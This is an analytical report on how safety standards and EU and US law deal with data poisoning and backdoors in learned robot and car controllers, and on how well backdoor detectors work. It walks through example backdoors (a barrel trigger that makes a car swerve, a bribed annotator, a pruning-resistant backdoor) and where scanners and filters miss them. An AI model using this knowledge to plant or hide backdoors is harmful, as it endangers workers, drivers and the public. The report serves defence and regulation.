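ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as "an incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the application built around it, including integration, commissioning, operation, maintenance and decommissioning (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, 2025). The company that integrates the arm into the workshop must therefore consider the knife and the mechanic. But it may have bought the policy from a third company, which neither part seems to cover.

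ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety" among the main changes to Part 1. On a generous reading, these cover a poisoned policy that injures a mechanic, since that is a matter of robot safety. According to an ELE Times article by an engineer who took part in the revision, the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and cites IEC TS 63074, which in turn defers to IEC 62443. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on complying with IEC 62443.

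Those references lead to a narrower reading. IEC TS 63074, according to its title, covers security as it relates to "safety-related control systems", the parts that carry out safety functions. IEC 62443 is a series on the security of industrial control systems. As practitioners describe it, a plant owner divides the plant into zones, controls the connections between them and chooses each zone's security level based on how capable an attacker the owner expects.

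| Threat to the workshop arm | Does it disable a safety function? | Likely result of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the plant network raises the speed limit from 0.25 to 2 m/s | Yes | The safety controller gets its own protected zone |
| Someone replaces the policy file on the robot | No | Perhaps a signature check, if the team looks beyond safety functions |
| Someone poisons the demonstrations the supplier trained on | No | Probably nothing, unless the team asks about the supplier's data |

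IEC 62443 offers some help against the third threat. One part covers how suppliers develop secure products, including how they handle outside components, and an integrator could use it to question the company that trained the policy. But its requirements are about development practices and software vulnerabilities, so the company might give reassuring answers even if a bribed annotator had poisoned its training data.

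ISO has sorted industrial robots into two classes, and ANSI mentions a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. A weak robot is safer in most respects, but it can still injure someone if it is holding a sharp tool such as a scalpel. KEBA's interviewees welcome a new Annex C, which lists the required safety functions and makes it clearer what a robot maker has to build. The list covers robots in general, so a rule about when a particular gripper may open would have to come from the integrator's risk assessment.

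### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and learned safety functions

Some makers also want to use learned components in safety functions, for example a neural network that recognises people on camera and slows the arm. The IEC 61508 series, on which many functional safety standards are based, gives little guidance on this, and some standards forbid it. TR 5469 offers a way to classify these uses, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

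It first asks what the AI does, which gives a usage level. The workshop examples here are not from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Network that recognises people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Network that warns a technician about a worn brake |
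| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions | Software that helps to design the stop function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Policy that often drives the arm into its speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Policy that the safety controller fully contains |

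Technology is also classified by how well engineers can assure it. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For Class II, engineers can supplement those standards with other methods to reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would do so. The Bureau of Indian Standards considers deep learning models more likely to fall in Class II or III, although the code libraries that run them can be Class I.

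In TR 5469's table, a Class III component has no adequate solution at levels A1 to C, while existing standards are enough for any class at level D. A maker therefore has a strong reason to put its policy at level D, which is fair for speed and distance if the safety controller is separate. But the test for level D is whether the AI affects a *safety function*, and dropping a part on the mechanic doesn't affect one. A policy that does this could therefore still be placed at level D, which gets the lightest treatment. TR 5469 also leaves out AI used in the design step of risk reduction, so it gives no method for making the policy itself less dangerous.

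### Malicious inputs and poisoning in TR 5469

TR 5469 lists resilience to malicious inputs among the properties that matter for AI in safety. It separates inputs that break the software, such as an oversized message that corrupts memory, from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Ordinary IT security standards deal with the first kind, but TR 5469 states that best practice for conventional systems is not sufficient for the second.

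Most of that discussion is about adversarial examples, with a short paragraph on "model poisoning" at the end. A later clause warns more specifically that developers often rent computing power from others for training, and that an attacker can design poisoned data to get past local testing, so that the network behaves correctly on normal test data and the problem stays dormant. This accurately describes a backdoor, and the public parts of the vehicle safety standards contain no such description.

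The report suggests tracking where data came from and who could change it. It also suggests pruning, in which engineers run clean inputs through the network, remove the neurons that barely respond and test it again. They can combine this with light retraining on data they have protected themselves. These steps are sensible, but Zhou and colleagues found that some backdoors survive retraining. Pruning works only if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs leave idle, and an attacker who expects pruning can try to build a backdoor that uses other neurons.

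TR 5469's advice on redundancy is probably more useful for learned safety functions. It recommends diversity, including different teams, labelling rules and training data, which would help keep redundant networks independent under attack.

According to a note in TR 5469, the report covers how to achieve functional safety when an AI-specific security threat is present, but not how to control the malicious action behind the threat. Another note calls the properties that resist attacks "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. One example might be random changes to the input, which the report mentions as a defence against adversarial examples. These could make an attack harder to aim but also make the robot's behaviour less repeatable, which safety engineers dislike.

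ISO and the IEC are replacing the report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has several parts and can contain requirements. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI has published the scope of one part, which includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". These could amount to a few paragraphs, much like those in the current report.

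### Service robots, mobile robots and humanoids

ISO 10218 applies only in industry. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, consumer products and medical robots, among others. ISO 13482 covers robots that help people outside industry, but it dates from 2014, before researchers began publishing backdoor attacks on neural networks. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly. A home robot that runs a learned policy would have the same problem as the workshop arm, but with no fence around it and no safety training for the people nearby.

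Humanoid robots in warehouses and factories have had no safety standard of their own. According to an ISO proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance actively. The planned ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028.

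The usual approach of cutting power is less safe for a robot that has to balance. If the safety controller cuts power to a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the robot falls with about 620 joules of energy, more than ten times that of the dropped part. The robot has to keep balancing until it has sat down or reached another stable position. Developers often train balance controllers in simulation, which makes the safe stop depend on a learned component. Under TR 5469 this would probably be usage level A1, and if the controller is in Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A backdoor in the controller could make the robot fall on someone, and pressing the stop button might not help.

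The public scope of ISO 25785-1 defines the robots it covers by how they move and balance, so it includes those with learned controllers as well as those with hand-written rules. DIN lists hazards that the draft excludes, such as extreme climates, radiation and handling molten metal. The list doesn't include attacks or learned control, but the draft may still have no requirements for them.

ISO has two related projects at an earlier stage, and either could include a rule on learned policies. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which covers requirements common to industrial and service robots, was a working draft in January 2026. The other project, for industrial mobile robots that don't need active balancing, was a working draft in December 2025. ISO also lists a working group on humanoid robot datasets under its robotics committee. If that group wrote rules on the provenance of demonstrations,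 they could do more against poisoning than the safety projects, depending on whether the safety standards refer to them.

### Protection against corruption in the EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers robots but not cars, which have their own type-approval law. A manufacturer must meet the essential requirements in Annex III before it sells a machine in the EU.

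The requirement closest to poisoning is section 1.1.9. The maker has to identify software and data that are critical for compliance and make sure they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". Poisoned training data is intentionally corrupted data in the ordinary sense of the words, but the section doesn't say when the protection has to begin or whether it covers data outside the machine. The section also requires the machine to identify its installed software and collect evidence of any intervention in it. That evidence would show if someone swapped the weights in the workshop, but not if the weights arrived with a backdoor already in them.

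Section 1.2.1 is stronger because it requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, and requires that errors in their logic not lead to one either. The published attacks make a poisoned policy foreseeable, much as they do under Regulation 155. The duty on logic errors doesn't depend on intent, so it might apply even if nobody found out who planted the backdoor.

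The maker has two ways to soften these duties. First, under a general principle, if the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet a requirement, the maker has to come as close as possible. Since no test can prove that a network has no backdoor, the dispute would be over how close the maker must come. Second, a cybersecurity certificate under an EU scheme creates a presumption that the machine meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate based on signed software and secure updates would not cover the demonstrations.

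### Third-party assessment and the task policy

For most machines, the maker assesses compliance itself. According to the European Parliament, six higher-risk categories need an outside assessor. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another covers machinery with such systems built in, for which the outside assessor assesses only those systems.

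It isn't clear which networks count as "self-evolving", because none of the regulation's 38 definitions explains the term. It could cover any behaviour that comes from training, or only components that keep learning after sale, which would exclude networks with fixed weights. Annex III supports the narrower reading by referring to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. Under that reading, a maker with a fixed network that detects people might avoid the strict category. Devices that detect people are also in another list, and their makers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

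Even on the broad reading, how the standards treat a learned component depends a lot on whether it performs a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk.

| Learned component | Safety function? | Outside assessment, on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that passes tools, inside conventional limits | No | No |
| Built-in network that detects people and slows the arm | Yes | Yes, for that system only |
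| The same network, sold separately as a safety component | Yes | Yes |
| Learned balance controller of a humanoid | Probably, if a safe stop depends on it | Probably |

The workshop policy doesn't need outside assessment, but the regulation still covers it. The policy is part of the control system, and section 1.2.1 applies to control systems whether or not they perform a safety function. Whether section 1.1.9 applies depends on the maker's risk assessment. If the maker relies on the policy to hand over knives handle first, the weights are critical for compliance and need protection. If the maker relies only on the speed and force limits, it can say the weights aren't critical. Relying only on the limits looks more cautious, but it leads to less protection for the component that can do the harm.

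An authority investigating after an injury would have some difficulty too. It can ask for source code, but the definition of source code requires it to be understandable to humans, and weights are not. It can also ask for the documentation needed to show conformity, which might include training records if the maker kept any. The regulation requires a log of software versions to be kept for five years, but only for safety software, so a maker could comply without recording which version of the task policy was running when the part fell.

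A July 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the full regime of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, to avoid overlap. *Regulation 2023/1230* will instead gain its own requirements for high-risk AI. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must write these so that they reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The new regulation will apply without them for about 18 months. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

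The new requirements might not apply to the workshop policy. They will apply to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. The amended definition of a safety component is broad enough to include the policy, since it covers components whose failure endangers people. But for products, the high-risk classification has also depended on whether the law requires outside assessment, which it doesn't for this policy.

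The customer may also change the policy after buying the robot. A machine that lacks only its application software counts as machinery, so a maker can sell the arm as a finished product and let customers download policies from elsewhere. A company that sells only task policies isn't selling a safety component, so it probably isn't a manufacturer under the regulation. Installing a new policy counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker hadn't planned for it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. A customer who downloads a backdoored policy and sees it work normally would have no reason to think they had made a substantial modification.

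## Which laws and general AI standards name data poisoning, and do they bind vehicles and robots?

The EU AI Act names both data poisoning and model poisoning, but its duty to defend against them doesn't apply directly to cars. Since an amendment in July 2026, that duty also doesn't apply directly to machinery, a category that includes most robots. The European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028, but for cars it only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules. Several general standards describe poisoning in more detail, but they are voluntary.

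### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI with a safety role in many regulated products. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's official text, requires these systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The 500 false barrel labels are an example of data poisoning, and the backdoored public backbone is an example of model poisoning.

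The wording still leaves room for argument. The paragraph begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", whereas a bribed annotator has permission to edit labels. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't mention authorisation, so it probably covers him anyway. The words "where appropriate" give a maker more latitude, since it might argue that rechecking 600 labels was appropriate to its risks. Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate that an authority could cite in reply. It asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but mainly for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares these provisions with recent machine-learning research and also finds shortcomings in them.

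Other articles cover suppliers of data and models. Article 10 requires sound data governance, including attention to where the data came from and how people labelled it. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system. Labelling is a service, so the agreement would have to specify the information and access that the labelling firm gives the maker. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, made breaches of this duty subject to possible fines.

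The duty does not apply to anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Whoever uploaded the backdoored lane-detection backbone would probably be exempt, so Article 25(4) is more useful against the bribed annotator than against poisoned models that developers download.

### Whether Article 15 reaches a car

For the lane-keeping network, the answer takes five steps.

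1. The network is a safety component. The amended definition includes any component whose failure endangers people. Purely convenience functions fall outside it, but a maker can't use that exception for a network that could steer the car into oncoming traffic.
2. The network is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1), because the car also needs outside approval before sale.
3. The Act divides product laws into two lists. The EU's two main type-approval laws for cars, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, are on the second list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows. This list is called Section B.
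4. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. They are Article 6(1), an article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112. Articles 10, 15 and 25 are not among them.
5. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account.

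The network is therefore classed as high-risk, but its maker has no duty under Article 15. Article 2(2) excludes cars from the high-risk obligations. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary for the transport sector, is therefore misleading when it gives 2 August 2028 as the date those obligations begin for vehicle safety components.

The remaining route is a weak duty on the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take the requirements "into account" when it adopts implementing acts on vehicle safety. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* gives the same wording for delegated acts under that regulation. The Commission could consider poisoning, decide that UN Regulation 155 already deals with it and add nothing. Neither article sets a deadline or makes the Commission reopen existing rules.

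Both articles have applied since 27 July 2026. In March, the Commission had used the power that Article 109 now qualifies to adopt an act on automated driving, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). It lets makers sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, where the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The regulation's recitals and articles do not mention AI.

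The March act requires a maker to extend most of its safety management requirements to every organisation involved in developing the automated driving system, including contracted service providers, through arrangements such as contracts or a quality management system. That covers a labelling firm. But these requirements are about managing safety, so a maker could meet them with a contract that sets accuracy targets, without ever asking how the firm would notice a bribed annotator.

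The Commission also wants EU rules on automated driving to match those of the United Nations. If that remains its aim, car makers' obligations on poisoning will probably depend more on the UN's work on AI than on Article 15.

### Whether Article 15 reaches a robot

The Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's full regime by moving it from Section A of the list of product laws, where Article 15 applies directly to high-risk systems, to Section B, which also covers cars. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the amendment was presented at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. According to EUROGIP, the change means that manufacturers won't, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

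The Commission has a much firmer duty for machinery than for cars.

| | Cars | Machinery, including most robots |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do with the high-risk requirements | Take them into account | Make sure that the relevant ones are reflected in the Machinery Regulation |
| Level of protection | Not specified | Consistent with the AI Act |
| When | Whenever it writes new rules on AI safety components | New requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 |

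For machinery, the Commission also has to reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but not Article 25. So even if the Commission does everything the Omnibus requires, a robot maker may have to defend against poisoned demonstrations without having to sign a written agreement with the firm that recorded them. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can also block the Commission's text by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for an extension.

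The new requirements might also not cover the workshop arm's policy, because it may not count as high-risk. The law could then require protection against poisoning for the data used to train a network that stops the arm near people, but not for the data used to train the policy that moves the arm.

Article 15 can still apply to robots outside machinery law. A surgical robot is a medical device, and medical devices are still in Section A. If it contains a high-risk learned component, Article 15 will apply to it directly from 2 August 2028. A robot with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, another Section A category, which might have brought ordinary robots back under Article 15. The Omnibus mostly prevents this, because a product no longer meets the condition of outside assessment if it needs that assessment only because of risks such as radio interference.

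Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. High-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as AI for managing road traffic, now have until 2 December 2027. From that date, suppliers of learned traffic-control systems will have to protect them against poisoned data, but the Act sets no date for cars to meet the same requirement.

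If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It isn't obvious whether fine-tuning on new data counts as a significant change. This matters for backdoors because retraining can introduce new poisoned data.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", roughly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The workshop arm qualifies if it connects to the workshop's network, and so does a home robot with an app. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and don't name data poisoning. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, mentions it as something for makers of high-risk AI products to consider.

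Its rule on third-party components is broader than the AI Act's. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence so that these components, including free and open-source software, don't compromise the product's security. This duty therefore applies to a robot maker that downloads a public backbone, even under an open-source licence. The manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of at least the main software components. An entry might give a policy's name, version and publisher, but it wouldn't identify the 2,000 demonstrations used to train the policy or the people who recorded them.

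The Cyber Resilience Act could fill a gap in machinery law, under which a company that sells only task policies probably isn't a manufacturer. The Act covers software sold separately, so the company could be responsible for the policy itself. But the Act defines software as computer code, and a policy's weights are numbers. A policy usually comes with code that runs it, which brings the product into scope, but a company that sold only a weights file might argue that the Act doesn't cover the file.

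Some reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, according to Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Suppose a robot maker learns that someone is using a red mug to make its robot arms drop parts on people. If the planted behaviour counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, as seems natural, the maker has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Other makers who bought the same policy could then learn of the problem before anyone exploits it in their robots.

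The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover approved cars because it excludes products under Regulation 2019/2144, as Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. According to a European Commission draft, the reason for the exclusion is that this regulation already makes UN Regulation 155 mandatory. In the same draft, the Commission expects Regulation 155 to become mandatory for new motorcycles and other light vehicles on 11 December 2027, the day the Act applies in full.

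According to Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the exclusion covers systems delivered within approved vehicles, but the same systems remain in scope when sold separately. If a maker builds a lane-keeping network into a new car, the network comes under Regulation 155. Another company that sells the same network in a kit for older cars has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, including its rule on open-source components.

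### The United States

US federal law does not require type approval for vehicles. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. None of these standards covers cybersecurity. NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity best practices warn about altered road signs and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning systems, which are adversarial examples rather than poisoning.

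A backdoor that makes a car swerve would be a safety defect no matter who planted it, so NHTSA could order a recall of every car with the same model weights, but only after someone had found the defect. A 2025 Commerce Department rule applies before anyone finds a defect. Starting with model year 2027, it bans automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, but it sets no requirements for how other suppliers train their models.

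Robots have even fewer specific rules. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has no robot-specific standard and relies on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. NIST's taxonomy describes poisoning more fully than any of the European laws, but it is voluntary.

### Security standards for AI

Four general standards or drafts address attacks on AI, and they differ in how much they require and how close they are to having legal effect.

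ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats specific to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) gives its publication date as 14 October 2026, and its public scope statement describes it as providing information. In 2025, Wooderson and colleagues gave a working title that included the word "guidance", which the final title omits. Published outlines of the draft include poisoning. ISO27001security, writing about the draft, expected about a page on each threat, covering what it is, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. A page is enough to alert a security team unfamiliar with backdoors, but probably not enough to help it decide how many labels to recheck.

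The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to support the AI Act. The draft was in early development in August 2025, according to the same article. Its measures against poisoning follow the structure of Article 15(5). Once the Commission lists such a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

That presumption could apply to robots before any robot-specific AI standard exists. Until the Commission lists standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, makers of high-risk machinery can rely on those listed under the AI Act. A robot maker might therefore use the final version of prEN 18282 to show that it has dealt with poisoning. No similar provision exists for cars.

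ETSI EN 304 223, already published by the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is the most specific of the four on provenance. Because developers may discover poisoning only after training, if at all, they must record where public training data came from and how they used it. A company that adopts a poorly documented model must justify the choice and assess the risk, and it must repeat evaluations on released models before using them. The records wouldn't stop the barrel attack, but after the first swerve they could help the maker find other images from the same source. The repeated evaluations would help only if they went beyond ordinary images.

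ISO/IEC AWI 26160 is the furthest from completion; ISO listed it as a newly registered project in June 2026. It adds notes on AI to the Common Criteria, a scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products, and considers new security requirements for AI functions. Its abstract doesn't mention poisoning. The project matters indirectly to cars because ISO/SAE 21434 takes its attack-potential scoring from ISO/IEC 18045, one of the documents the project extends. Notes on how to score attacks on AI might settle whether the months between the false labels and the first swerve count as elapsed time in that scoring.

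The table lists a document as binding on vehicles or robots only if the law requires makers to comply with it, not if only a purchase contract does.

| Document | Names poisoning | Binds vehicles | Binds robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, data and model poisoning | No, but the Commission must take it into account in new rules | Machinery: through requirements due by 2 August 2028. Surgical robots: directly from that date, if high-risk |
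| Cyber Resilience Act | Only in a recital | No, except parts sold separately | Yes, in full from 11 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes, according to outlines of the draft | No | No |
| prEN 18282 | Yes | No | No, but could support a presumption of conformity |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC AWI 26160 | Not in its abstract | No | No |
| US vehicle safety law | No | Yes, through general safety duties | No |
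| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No | No |

UN Regulation 155 doesn't refer to any of the four standards, but its requirement to follow "best practices" in development gives authorities a way to use them. An authority could ask a car maker why it doesn't keep the records of training data that ETSI EN 304 223 requires. The maker could reply that the standard isn't specific to vehicles and that Regulation 155 cites ISO/SAE 21434 instead, but it would still have to explain how it had dealt with the risk.

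## Would the accepted tests and controls reveal a backdoor, and what further evidence is available?

The accepted tests and controls would probably miss a well-made backdoor. Most of them either measure behaviour on ordinary inputs or confirm that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, and a network poisoned during training does well on both. Researchers have also built tools that search for backdoors directly. Some find about nine in ten of the backdoors in their test sets, but they do worse on attacks their designers didn't anticipate, and few of the tests involve anything close to a car.

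### What the accepted evidence would show

The table applies each kind of accepted evidence to the barrel attack on the lane-keeping network, in which 500 images carry the false label "hard left".

| Evidence | What it measures | What it would show of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on held-out data | Errors on images kept back from training | Almost nothing. If the held-out images come from the poisoned batch, the swerve even counts as correct |
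| Scenario and mileage testing | Failures in planned or chance scenes | Nothing unless the barrel turns up |
| Robustness tests | Change in output when an image is blurred, noisy or slightly altered | Little, because the altered images still contain no barrel |
| Penetration and fuzz testing | Weaknesses in software and access controls | Perhaps a way into the labelling platform, but not the planted behaviour |
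| Data-quality checks | Wrong labels and missing kinds of scene | Some of the false labels, but no correctly labelled poison |
| Signatures and hashes | Whether a file has changed since signing | Only tampering after that point |
| Supplier questionnaires | What the supplier knows and will admit | Missing controls, but not a bribed employee |
| Field monitoring | Odd behaviour of cars in use | The backdoor after its first use, if the logs keep the camera images |

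In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and trained clean counterparts on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean counterparts'. On one of the four, a test of truthfulness, scores moved by up to 10%, so a test unrelated to the trigger can pick up a side effect of poisoning. But detecting the shift requires a clean counterpart for comparison, which a car maker that buys a finished network doesn't have.

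In a typical robustness test, testers add fog or sensor noise to an ordinary road photograph and check that the steering angle hardly changes. The poisoned network passes because a foggy photograph of an empty road still doesn't contain the barrel that triggers the backdoor. In a tougher version, a program searches for the small patch of pixels that changes the steering most. A maker should ask a supplier for this version because it is nearly a search for the trigger.

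A penetration tester who breaks into the labelling platform has found a way to plant a backdoor, but doesn't learn whether anyone has already used it. Hashes have a similar limit. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoned training images as a high risk, call them easy to inject and give "dataset integrity monitoring" as the treatment, which a team could take to mean hashing the dataset. If the false labels were already there when the team computed the hash, it would detect only later changes, including corrections to those labels.

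### Filtering the training data

A common way to filter out poisoned images is to train a network on the suspect dataset and compare its internal activations for images with the same label. Poisoned images often produce different activations from clean ones because the network relies on the trigger, rather than the road, to assign the label.

The filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned images. Suppose the maker discards the 1% most unusual of its 100,500 images, and this removes 90% of the 500 poisoned barrel images. The maker has then also discarded 555 unpoisoned images, and 50 poisoned ones remain. Han and colleagues misled lane detectors with 20 poisoned images. Clean-label poisoned images are harder still to filter out, since the network can reach the right answer from the lane markings and the images may not stand out.

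The main US government programme on backdoors did not cover filtering, so its results don't help a maker with the dataset it labels itself.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced that programme, TrojAI, in 2019. It aimed to find backdoors in finished models, whose buyers often can't see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. NIST and other test teams trained sets of clean and backdoored models, kept some secret and ran the competing teams' detectors on those.

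The competitors settled on two methods. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models, when the tester has known clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion starts from a suspected behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. For the lane-keeping network, a program would take ordinary road images and adjust a patch of pixels until the network turned hard left on nearly all of them. If a small patch can do this, the network may have a backdoor. Inversion needs much more computing, but it was arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

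The result closest to driving concerns object detectors, the networks that find things such as cars and pedestrians in an image. A scanner called ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy over 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while some older scanners took 50 hours. Its average accuracy implies roughly 35 misclassified models, but doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms.

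ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger is a patch, because most physical triggers for object detectors are. It might well find a sticker or a patch of mud, but probably not a manoeuvre by two other cars, which has no fixed shape in the image.

Another team tested a backdoor detector on reinforcement-learning policies in two simulated environments where the agent has to avoid lava. The detector measures how strongly each part of an observation influences the policy's decision, and compares the pattern with those of known clean and backdoored policies. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random backdoored policy as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 99% in the first environment and 98% in the second without retuning. Guessing would give 50%. To copy the method, a car maker would need to train many driving policies, some with backdoors, to serve as examples.

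### Weak backdoors, false alarms and removal

Most of the backdoors in the competition worked nearly every time, but testers also tried the detectors on less reliable ones. In one language-model round, the top four detectors had an AUC of 100% on the original test set. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the results varied widely and the worst fell to about chance. That sample is small, and the effect depends on the detector and the task. In a question-answering round, the median drop was under five percentage points.

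An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who targets a whole fleet. If 50 cars an hour pass the barrel and the backdoor works one time in five, it commands a swerve in about ten cars an hour. A maker that reports a detector's results only for reliable backdoors would leave out this kind of attack.

Clean models also learn shortcuts by accident, and scanners often flag these shortcuts as backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. For a car, this kind of false alarm is useful. If a clean network swerves at some object, developers have found a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and they need to fix it whether or not anyone planted it.

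Other false alarms come from the way a supplier trained its model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in the tests, but also two of six clean models. Those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With rescaled measurements, the detector flagged none of the clean models and still caught all the backdoored ones in that run. But for one family of models, the alarm threshold rests on a single clean example. A car maker that scans a supplier's network seldom knows the learning rate, so it should expect similar false alarms.

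Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, even once it has been found. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which TR 5469 also suggests, but used a different method to choose which parts to remove. Removing half of the attention heads, a component of language models, reduced the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Another type of backdoor, which made answers hostile, worked in 46% of cases before pruning and in 61% to 81% after the team removed 90% of the network. At that point, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

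### Scanners for language models

Robot policies increasingly contain language models, so backdoor scanners for those models are relevant. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs. Many of these reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
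2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It tests each piece for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and less like its usual answers.
4. It adds the best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the behaviour changes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that make the model write insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models. By the earlier calculation for a clean test record, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

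When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a maker scans 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor. The scanner has an 88% chance of catching the bad model and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would produce about ten false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. The scan is still worthwhile if someone has time to investigate about ten models, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a supplier outright.

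Results also depend on who runs the test. BAIT, the scanner that won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where Bullwinkel and colleagues could finish running it. Their own scanner found 67% to 100% of the same backdoors.

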